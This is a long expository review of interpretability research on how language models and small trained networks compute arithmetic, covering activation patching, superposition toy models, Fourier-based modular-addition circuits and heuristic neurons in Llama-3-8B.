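# Polysemanticity in arithmetic circuits: how far language models do sums with entangled, multi-purpose components

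## What polysemantic, superposed and modular mean for a circuit

Large language models can answer a short sum such as 226 − 68 in one step. Researchers studying how they do this mostly find many small components, several with more than one function, whose contributions add up to the right answer. They have not found a complete version of the column method taught in school, though some experiments do point to separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. Researchers still disagree about whether the arithmetic itself is entangled or only looks entangled because they describe it one neuron at a time.

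Research on arithmetic circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained neural network does through its internal parts. Arithmetic suits the field because every prompt has one right answer, and a researcher can change a single digit or the operator while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. A component is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is one way a network might store information, and it produces such components. A mechanism is modular if its parts each do one sub-task and can change without disturbing the rest. People often conflate the three, which matters because different experiments test them.

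### From prompt to answer

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "226 - 68 =" as its running example. The paper covers four open models that had no extra training on arithmetic, and its most detailed results concern Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. In Llama-3-8B every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so the prompt has four positions: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The answer, 158, is also a single token, so the model has to produce it in one step, without earlier digits to build on.

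A transformer, the architecture behind these models, keeps a running vector at each position. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as a representation of the token at that position. The transformer is a stack of blocks that read the vector and add to it. Each block has attention heads, which move information between positions, for example from the position of 226 to the equals sign. It also has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. After the last block, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and higher logits mean higher probabilities.

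Nikankin and colleagues found a fairly simple circuit for sums in Llama-3-8B. The first MLP layer matters at the positions of the two numbers and the operator. A few attention heads then each copy information from one of those positions to the equals sign, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model raise the logit of the right answer. They also trained a linear classifier on the model's internal vectors, and it could predict the answer with high accuracy only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 onwards.

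Most of the argument about entanglement concerns those later MLP layers, and it starts from one equation. Leaving out constant terms, the output of an MLP layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{n} a_n \, v_n$$

where $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, a number that the layer computes afresh for each input, and $v_n$ is a vector that training has fixed once and for all. A neuron can only decide how much of its own vector to add. Apart from a rescaling step at the end of the model, its direct push on the logit for 158 is its activation times the degree to which $v_n$ points towards 158. Many of the neurons in question are heuristic neurons, which fire for a simple numerical pattern (say, a subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180) and push up every answer that fits it. No such neuron singles out 158. The sum does.

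### Circuits, and how researchers test them

A circuit is the subset of a model's components, with the connections among them, that is enough to perform a given task. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) define a circuit as a subgraph of a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Nikankin and colleagues start with heads and layers, then examine single neurons. Two papers can therefore both report an "arithmetic circuit" but describe it at quite different levels of detail.

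The usual way to find the components is activation patching. One runs the model on a second prompt, e.g. "21 + 17 =", and stores its activations. Then one runs it on "226 - 68 =" but overwrites the output of a single head or layer with the stored value. If 158 loses probability, or 38 gains it, that component carried something on which the answer depends. Nikankin and colleagues score the effect as the average of two relative changes:

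$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38) - P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158) - P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

with $P$ the probability before patching and $P^*$ the probability after. If patching triples the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and halves that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, the two terms are 2 and 1, and the score is 1.5.

The second prompt determines what such an experiment can reveal. "21 + 17 =" differs from the original in both numbers and the operator, so patching from it identifies any component that responds to either number or the operator. Patching from "226 - 67 =" would identify only components whose activity changes when the last digit of the second number changes.

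Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping it, by setting the activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Averaging over arithmetic prompts, as Nikankin and colleagues do, leaves in place whatever a component does on all of them alike and takes out only what depends on the particular sum. With ablation one can ask how much of the model's performance a proposed circuit accounts for when everything outside it is gone. This is its faithfulness:

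$$F = \frac{\text{score of circuit} - \text{score with all ablated}}{\text{score of model} - \text{score with all ablated}}$$

Suppose the full model scores 1.0, the model with every component ablated scores 0.25, and the circuit alone scores 0.97. Then $F = 0.72 / 0.75 = 0.96$. These scores are invented, but 0.96 is the average that Nikankin and colleagues report for their Llama-3-8B circuit across the four operators. Their score is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so a score below 1 on a prompt means that another token has a higher logit than the correct one. An $F$ of 0.96 therefore does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of sums right.

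Faithfulness figures from different papers are also hard to compare. Kisako and colleagues patch everything outside the circuit with activations from a prompt that has a different right answer, rather than ablating it. On their scale, zero means the result is as bad as with the wrong prompt, and scores can fall below zero or rise above one. They also had to decide where a circuit stops, and tried three boundaries: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest set of edges with a faithfulness above 0.85. Even a high figure shows only that a set of parts is enough for the task, not how the parts divide the work or whether they also do other work.

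### Four claims behind the word "entangled"

People sometimes call a circuit entangled when a single neuron serves several features, a feature being a property of the input that the model represents, such as "the sum ends in 5". This is polysemanticity in the strict sense. To support it, one would record the neuron's activation for every pair of operands, find two or more unrelated patterns in the resulting grid, and then show that ablating the neuron impairs the model's handling of each. The ablation is necessary because it is easy to see a pattern in what makes a neuron fire. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which 82% of randomly chosen directions in a network received confident descriptions, compared with 80% of its actual coordinates. Whether patterns count as unrelated also depends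 on how one describes the numbers. A neuron that fires for 7, 17, 27 and so on responds to many disconnected values if numbers are described by magnitude, but to exactly one feature if they are described by last digit.

A different claim is that a function is distributed, with many neurons each contributing a little. Researchers test this by ablating neurons one at a time and then in growing groups. The function is distributed if no single ablation matters much and performance recovers only when a large group is restored. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each middle and late MLP layer were enough for high faithfulness. They call this set sparse because it is only about 1.5% of a layer, but over the later half of the model it adds up to about 3,200 neurons per operator. The number of neurons doesn't show whether they are polysemantic, because thousands of neurons can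 produce an answer together even if each responds to a single pattern.

People also say "entangled" when one component serves several tasks, for instance addition and subtraction, or sums in digits and sums in words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single circuit supports different behaviours. The simplest test is to measure how much two circuits overlap. Kisako and colleagues divide the number of edges the circuits share by the number that appear in either, so two circuits of 100 edges with 20 in common score 20/180, or 0.11. Even when the score is low, the circuit for one task might be able to carry out the other, so they add a causal test called cross-task faithfulness. They run the model on task A with only the edges of task B's circuit intact and all the others patched, and measure how much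 of the performance on A survives.

The results of both tests depend on how finely the model is divided into components, because two tasks may use the same MLP layer but different neurons inside it. They also depend on how many neurons per layer are counted as important. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the most important neurons for sums in symbols, in program code and in word problems. It found that the three-way overlap peaked at roughly 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as the lists grew longer, so a researcher who kept 1,000 per layer would have reported less sharing in the same model.

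The strongest claim is that sub-tasks cannot change separately. Suppose someone finds a group of neurons that seems to handle the units digit, and patches its activations from "347 - 43 =" (answer 304) into "226 - 68 =" (answer 158). If the mechanism is modular, the model should now answer 154, with only the last digit changed. If it answers 131, the group was doing something else as well. The reverse test, changing the tens and checking the units, is also needed because the dependence might run only one way. "Entangled" should be reserved for this claim, because it concerns the mechanism and not just a list of parts. It does not follow from the other claims, since a units group could pass these tests even if it consisted of hundreds of neurons that all process French grammar on other prompts.

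### Two small examples

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that requires the directions to overlap and a single procedure to be able to read every feature back to within a stated tolerance. Their smallest two-dimensional example has three features, A, B and C.

Give each feature an arrow of length one, and set the three arrows 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two is then −0.5. To store an input, multiply each arrow by the strength of its feature and add up the results. To read a feature back, take the inner product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow and replace any negative result with zero. (This clipping is the function known as ReLU, common in neural networks.)

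| Strengths of A, B, C | Raw readings | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is perfect when one feature is active. When two are active at full strength, it returns both at half strength, and if one is much weaker than the other, the weaker one disappears from the readout. In both cases, a better procedure designed for at most two active features could still recover both strengths exactly from the stored vector. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the stored vector is the same as for an empty input, so no procedure can distinguish the two inputs.

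Now suppose the two dimensions are two neurons, with A's arrow along the first neuron's axis. The first neuron responds to all three features, and the second responds to B and C. In this example superposition causes the polysemanticity, and no change of axes will remove it, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions.

The other example has only two features, and their arrows are perpendicular. If each arrow lies along a neuron's axis, each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both arrows by 45 degrees makes A (0.71, 0.71) and B (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the features are not in superposition, because they are still perpendicular and inner products with the arrows recover each feature's strength exactly, even when both are active.

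The two cases respond differently to interventions. In the rotated example, setting the first neuron to zero while A alone is active lowers A's reading from 1 to 0.5 and raises B's from 0 to 0.5, even though B is not active. A researcher studying one neuron at a time would conclude that A and B are entangled, but one who knew the arrows could delete everything along A's direction and leave B untouched. Researchers who replace neurons with sparse learned features, as in work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, hope to separate features in this way. With the three arrows at 120 degrees, this only partly works. Deleting everything along A's direction while B alone is active lowers B's reading from 1 to 0.75, because the two arrows are not perpendicular.

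The likelihood of a plain rotation in a real model depends on the part of the model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes spaces with a privileged basis, in which the architecture makes the individual axes special, from spaces without one. The residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate it and rotate the surrounding weights to match, and the model would behave identically, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything. Inside an MLP layer, a nonlinear function is applied to each neuron separately, which gives features an incentive to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Random initialisation still put several features on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty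 on activity during training kept them there.

### Why rare features might share

Most later work on superposition starts from the account in *Toy Models of Superposition*, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard. They trained very small networks to compress a list of $n$ made-up features into a smaller number of dimensions, $m$, and then reconstruct the list. Each feature was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The reconstruction was $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where the columns of $W$ are the features' arrows and $b$ is an adjustable offset. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on some features than on others.

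The network had two dimensions in which to represent five features. When no feature was ever zero, it represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between the benefit of representing one more feature and the interference it causes. In a network without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss in proportion to $(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$, and storing more features than the network has dimensions never lowers the loss. With the ReLU, when a single feature is active, a negative overlap produces a negative reading on the others, which the ReLU clips to zero. Interference then adds to the loss mainly when several features are active together,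 which is uncommon when features are rare. With five features each absent 90% of the time, about four in five of the non-empty inputs contain exactly one.

Shi and colleagues work through the arithmetic for a simple case, two features in one dimension. Let each feature be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. A network that stores one feature and always outputs 0 for the other has an expected squared error of $p$. A network that stores the two as +1 and −1 on the same line errs only when both are active, because they cancel and both read as absent. Its expected error is $2p^2$, which is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.1$, the error is 0.1 when storing one feature and 0.02 when storing both. At $p = 0.01$, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002.

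It is unclear how this applies to sums. "The sum ends in 5" and "the sum ends in 6" are never true together, so they could share a direction with little interference. To arrive at 155, however, the model must be able to read "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum lies between 150 and 160" at once. Features within a mutually exclusive family might therefore share directions more than features from different families, but the toy model does not settle this because its features are independent.

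Elhage and colleagues proposed that real networks might be noisy simulations of larger, sparser ones, but wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their small models. Four years later, Shi and colleagues find much of that caution still warranted. One reason is that the main toy experiments train a network to store features and reproduce them, whereas a model doing a sum has to compute a feature that was not in its input. The evidence on computing is thinner and more contested. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a simple nonlinear function to each of 100 sparse features, and it did better than it would have by handling 50 features and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an extra linear term in the training target, and found that it disappeared when the term was removed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim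 (2026) then trained a network on the target without that term. Under the usual squared error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the others. Under a fourth-power error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it learned a shared code in which each neuron handled 10 to 12 features.

No one has shown superposition in the strict sense in a trained language model. That would require a list of features, a readout procedure, a tolerance, and a count of recoverable features that exceeds the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues found no such count for any of the trained networks they surveyed. Nor has anyone measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from crowding, how much from rotated axes and how much from accidents of training. A neuron with two meanings in an arithmetic circuit is therefore, by itself, weak evidence for any of these causes.

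## Small networks trained only on modular addition

Researchers have come closest to fully describing a network's arithmetic algorithm by studying very small networks trained only on modular addition. Such a network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. This work is a useful standard for judging the language-model studies because the researchers could state the computation as a formula, replace the network's parts with it, and check that the answers stayed correct.

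Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one block and 512 neurons on sums modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking. Memorised pairs don't help with new ones, so by then the network had to be computing the sum in some way.

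### The trigonometric method

The network first turns each number into an angle. Its embedding, the table that assigns a vector to every input number, represents a as

$$a \mapsto (\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the point travels round a circle as a runs from 0 to p. The network uses several frequencies at once.

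It then combines the two angles. Call them $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. Their total is $w_k(a+b)$, the angle of the sum, and the network gets its cosine and sine from the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\cos\beta$$

This is the hard step because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and the linear parts of a network can only add. Nanda and colleagues attribute the multiplication to the attention and MLP layers together.

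Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c:

$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c$$

For a given c, the factors $\cos w_k c$ and $\sin w_k c$ are constants, so fixed output weights can compute the score. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. The logit for c is the sum of these scores over the frequencies.

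Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The right answer is 8 − 7 = 1.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, 0 and 2 score nearly as high as the correct answer, 1, because they are next to it on the circle. The other frequencies place the seven numbers around the circle in different orders, so each gives high scores to different wrong answers, and these near misses cancel when the scores are added.

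For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from the best wrong answer, which would score 0.998. The five together, weighted equally, are enough to separate them clearly, with scores of 5 and about 2.6.

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually strong. Nanda and colleagues found that the matrix from neurons to logits has only ten directions of substantial size, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When they kept only those directions in the neurons' activity, the loss (the error that training minimises) fell by half. When they removed those ten directions instead, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing. Replacing the activations of 433 neurons with fitted trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3%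 and did not change accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues also used the formula to study how the network had learned. They measured the loss at earlier stages of training with only the five frequencies left in the output. This loss began to fall thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, so the network had been developing the method while it still appeared to be memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, treats grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. The account is approximate, though. The sum of cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and 79 of the 512 neurons fell short of the threshold for a single-frequency fit.

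### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and asked whether networks always learn it. With p = 59, they compared a standard one-block transformer with a version whose constant attention can only add the two embeddings before the MLP layer.

Half the sum of two points on a circle is their midpoint, and for one frequency it is

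$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two points. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network has to work out which line that is, or equivalently which pair of opposite slices of the disc the midpoint falls in, hence "pizza". This takes an absolute value instead of a multiplication, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value. The score for c becomes

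$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. For 3 + 5 with p = 7, the factors at the three frequencies are 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90. The right answer now scores 1.75 in total and its best rival 0.22, a smaller margin than the clock's but still a comfortable one.

On a single circle, the pizza algorithm can't determine the sum of two numbers whose points are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. With 12 numbers, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have the same midpoint although their sums are 8 and 10. No pair is exactly opposite when p is odd, but some come close, and a network needs circles with other frequencies to get these right. The constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its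 circles and 91.4% when they kept three.

Two tests separated the networks. In a pizza network, a small change to a's embedding should affect a logit in the same way as a small change to b's. The similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, against about 75% for the clock formula. They also found networks between the clock and the pizza, some that ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel, and some that used no circles.

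Later work disputes that these are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, studied transformers and plain MLP networks with one to four layers. They found that first-layer neurons in all of them fit one formula, which they call the simple neuron. Before the ReLU, its value is

$$\cos(w_k a + \phi_a) + \cos(w_k b + \phi_b)$$

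with one frequency and two phases, which are fixed shifts along the wave. They see clock and pizza as two versions of a single strategy modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which one can recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13, it must be 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is in all of these sets. By their estimate, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p.

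In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, many of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) made the stronger claim that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. They grouped neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. In both the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, the inputs to these neurons formed the pizza's flat disc. They also backed the claim with 703 newly trained networks of each design.

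Their own figures support a weaker claim. The statistical distance between standard and constant attention in where neurons fire most strongly was 0.03, compared with nearly 0.2 between either of them and a network that receives the two embeddings side by side. But on the gradient test the two were 0.78 apart, which they label a very strong difference in their appendix. They also report that attention gives some neurons in the standard transformer an extra term in a + b. The two designs probably start from nearly the same representation and differ in how much multiplication attention does. All three papers still describe most networks in terms of circles, each with its own frequency.

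### Why each neuron has one frequency

Most neurons in these networks respond to a single frequency, though in principle a neuron could mix several. In Nanda and colleagues' network, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner pattern in a network with one hidden layer, trained on every pair with p = 23. Each of its 512 neurons settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11. Each neuron's weights for the two inputs shared a phase φ, and its output weights had phase 2φ.

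The doubled phase makes sense if one replaces the ReLU with squaring, as He and colleagues do in their theory. Squaring $\cos(w_k a + \phi) + \cos(w_k b + \phi)$ produces the term $\cos(w_k(a+b) + 2\phi)$, which contains the sum. It also produces several terms that the network doesn't want. After multiplying by the output weight $\cos(w_k c + 2\phi)$ and averaging over neurons with evenly spread phases, what remains is

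$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos w_k(a+b-c) + \tfrac{1}{4}\cos w_k(2a-c) + \tfrac{1}{4}\cos w_k(2b-c)$$

The first term is the clock's score. The other two are an error that averaging cannot remove, and they raise the scores of the answers 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 with p = 7 and all three frequencies, the right answer scores 1.25, 2a and 2b (6 and 3 modulo 7) each score 0.375, and the rest score −0.5. So no single neuron gives a reliable score, and the answer depends on many neurons with different phases. In the terms used for language models, the function is distributed, even though each neuron has a simple description.

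There are two kinds of theory about why training produces such neurons. One describes the best possible network. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended an earlier proof to sums of more than two numbers. The proof concerns which network has the largest margin, the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest logit of any wrong answer, when the total size of the weights is limited. If the network is wide enough (4(p − 1) neurons for two numbers), the margin is largest when each neuron has a single frequency and the network uses every frequency. That matches the network with p = 23 but not the transformer that used five frequencies out of 56. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number of frequencies, but the theorem doesn't cover networks with either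 addition.

The other kind follows training itself. He and colleagues showed that a neuron's random starting weights contain a little of each frequency, and that the one that is strongest and has the best-aligned phases grows exponentially faster than the others until only it remains. A second paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proved that this happens to every neuron with probability one, given squared activations, the complete table of sums and an idealised form of gradient descent. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes the fair objection that writing the weights as waves from the start presupposes that waves are relevant. It derives the dominant frequencies from statistics of the training data instead.

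### A neuron with no frequency

The proof does not extend to every activation function. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) studied the smallest possible case, a network with one ReLU neuron. The question was whether training must leave the neuron with a single frequency if it is active at the start. It came from a list of open problems that Claude Fable 5, an AI model, drafted under Lionel Levine's direction.

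Memana chose starting weights so that the neuron activates only for the pair 0 + 0, where its output lowers the logit of the correct answer, 0. Training therefore reduces the neuron's activation. Once the activation reaches zero, the neuron no longer affects the loss, so its weights stop changing. The input weights then have one value at 0 and a different value shared by all other numbers. This spike at 0 contains all frequencies in equal amounts, a third each for p = 7 and 1/56 each for p = 113.

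An appendix, drafted by another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reviewed by Memana, adds a case in which the neuron's output raises the logit of the correct answer and the neuron keeps firing for 0 + 0 alone. It has memorised one entry in the addition table, and its spectrum also approaches the flat one.

Both outcomes persist under small changes to the starting weights, so each has a positive probability under random initialisation. That probability may be tiny, because the construction needs every pair but one to start switched off, which is very unlikely for independent Gaussian weights when p is large. The results also depend on the region where a ReLU outputs exactly zero. Squaring has no such region, so the results do not conflict with the proof by He and colleagues. A single neuron also cannot learn the whole table. Memana refutes the general claim that training on modular addition forces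 an active neuron into one frequency, though one frequency is still a good description of most neurons in the networks that solve the task.

### Many numbers, one description

In the network with p = 113, the input to a neuron with frequency 14 and phase zero peaks at 14 places as a varies, near 0, 8, 16, 24 and so on. Like the neuron that fires for 7, 17 and 27, it looks polysemantic only if one describes numbers by size. In frequency terms it is a single wave, fully described by its frequency, phase and overall scale. Memana's memorising neuron responds to exactly one sum, but in frequency terms it is as mixed as a neuron can be.

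A single wave nearly reproduces the activations of most neurons, and the network still works when that wave replaces the neuron. This suggests that frequencies are more than a convenient way to describe the activations. Writing the activations as a sum of waves would not show this, because any list of 113 activations can be written exactly that way with enough waves. A claim about a heuristic neuron in a language model should pass the same kind of test.

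The description also divides the network into parts, one for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues assigned 44 neurons to frequency 14, and the output weights of those neurons contain almost only the sine and cosine of that frequency. Removing one frequency doesn't change the scores that the others contribute. But these parts don't correspond to the steps of a written sum, because each frequency contributes to the score of the whole answer and none handles the units or the carry.

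A language model would probably be less tidy than this network, which has only one task. Its five frequencies need ten directions in a residual stream of 128 dimensions, so there is enough room without superposition. A neuron in Llama-3-8B is also used to process ordinary text, and the wave that fits its activity on sums might explain little of its activity elsewhere.

The network also has only 12,769 possible input pairs, so Nanda and colleagues could record each neuron on all of them. No one can do this for every prompt a language model might receive, although it is feasible for a table of short sums. Modular addition also favours circular representations because it wraps round, unlike ordinary addition. However, researchers have since found sines and cosines in the number representations of pretrained models.

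Nanda and colleagues found that their networks grokked only with weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) or some other form of regularisation. Their analysis also took much manual work. They caution that they studied a simple task solved with a single circuit, while larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks.

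## Llama-3-8B: single neurons acting as arithmetic rules of thumb

No one has reduced a pretrained language model's arithmetic to a formula as complete as the one for modular addition. The main attempt to explain it neuron by neuron is by Nikankin and colleagues, released in October 2024 and published at ICLR 2025. They conclude that the model adds up the outputs of thousands of neurons, each following a crude rule about the numbers, instead of using a single procedure. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

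"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" studies Llama-3-8B, the larger Llama-3-70B, and two older open models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Every prompt took the form "226 - 68 =", with two numbers between 0 and 300 and one of the four basic operators. Division ignored remainders, so 45 ÷ 4 gave 11. The researchers excluded prompts whose answers were negative or longer than one token. For each operator, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it, and the model had answered all 200 correctly.

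The models differ greatly in how well they do these sums:

| Accuracy (%) | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |

The division scores overstate the two older models' ability, because half of the permitted division prompts have the answer 0. Nikankin and colleagues report similar circuits in all four models, but only the Llama models are competent over this range. The details below concern Llama-3-8B unless another model is named.

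### Attention carries the numbers, MLP layers produce the answer

The outline of the circuit comes from an earlier study by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They patched whole attention and MLP layers, mainly in GPT-J. Patching from a question with different numbers usually changes both the operands and the answer, so a large effect doesn't show which of the two a layer carries. They therefore also ran a version in which the operands changed but the answer stayed the same, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18.

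In the first version, where the answer changed, the MLP layers in the second half of GPT-J, at the last position, accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLP layers (measured on a logarithmic scale). Their share fell to 4.4% in the second version, where only the operands changed, which suggests that these layers supply the answer. The attention layers with the largest effect were much the same in both versions, as expected if they carry the operands.

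Stolfo and colleagues found the same drop in three other models. To check that the late MLP layers do more than output numbers, they had GPT-J simply repeat a number from the prompt, and the share of these layers was 8.7%. As another check, they fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on three-number questions, which the models had been bad at. Its accuracy reached about 40%, and the share of its late MLP layers rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

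Stolfo and colleagues also ranked the 4,096 output coordinates of one MLP layer in GPT-J by their effect on different tasks. The top 400 for sums in digits and the top 400 for sums in number words overlapped by 50%. The overlap with the top 400 for repeating a number was 22–23%, and with the top 400 for recalling facts it was 9–10%, the level expected by chance. Stolfo and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but each one is a sum over all the layer's neurons, as the word is used here. The overlaps therefore suggest that the layer does different work on different tasks, but they don't show whether any individual neuron is specialised.

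Nikankin and colleagues then studied individual attention heads. Six heads are enough for a faithfulness of 0.96 or more in addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs 20 and reaches only 0.90. All four operations share three heads, one attending to the first number, one to the operator and one to the second number. To check that such a head copies only the token it attends to, they blocked all earlier attention into that token's position, and the circuit worked as well as before.

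Before these heads act, the first MLP layer adds information to each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers that end in 8, another to numbers above 100, and a third to numbers near 17 or 170. The later MLP layers have to turn this information into an answer.

### Neurons that matter for each operator

Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons in those layers one at a time at the equals sign to see how the layers do arithmetic. Few neurons had a large effect, and the rest of the study covers the 200 with the largest effects in each layer, or 3,200 per operator.

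The paper reports that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it, and so treats the four operators as separate circuits at this level. Its appendix suggests more sharing. The sets for two operators overlap by 54% on average, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. At that overlap, two sets of 3,200 share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each, so typically no more than about 30% of an operator's neurons can be unique to it. The 45% probably refers to the combined list for two operators, because 46% of that list belongs to only one of them.

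### Reading a neuron with the logit lens

Nikankin and colleagues examined each neuron's activation and the fixed vector that the activation scales. For each operator, they ran the model on every permitted pair of operands and plotted the neuron's activation as a grid. Many grids showed recognisable patterns, such as stripes, bands or regular lattices.

To see which tokens a neuron promotes, they applied the logit lens, a technique from 2020, to the neuron's fixed vector. The logit lens applies the model's last step, which turns the final vector into logits, to a vector from inside the model. One neuron in layer 31, the last layer, is active for sums in the 250s, and the ten numbers its vector promotes most are 250 to 259.

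Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a direct heuristic if it responds to a pattern involving both operands and its vector promotes answers that fit the pattern. An indirect heuristic responds to a single operand, and often its vector doesn't promote any sensible group of answers. For example, a neuron in layer 16 responds when the first number in an addition is small, but the numbers it promotes most include 922, 169, 322 and 258. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that indirect heuristics supply information to later layers.

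In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) used the logit lens to track how the residual stream of GPT-NeoX-20B changes from layer to layer, with prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". The first operand was the top prediction after some attention layer in 49% of prompts, and the second in 45%. Neither appeared among the top predictions after any MLP layer. The right answer began to emerge after the MLP layers around layers 35 to 40, and usually became the top prediction only at the last layer, 44. With numbers below 100, it became the top prediction by about layer 34.

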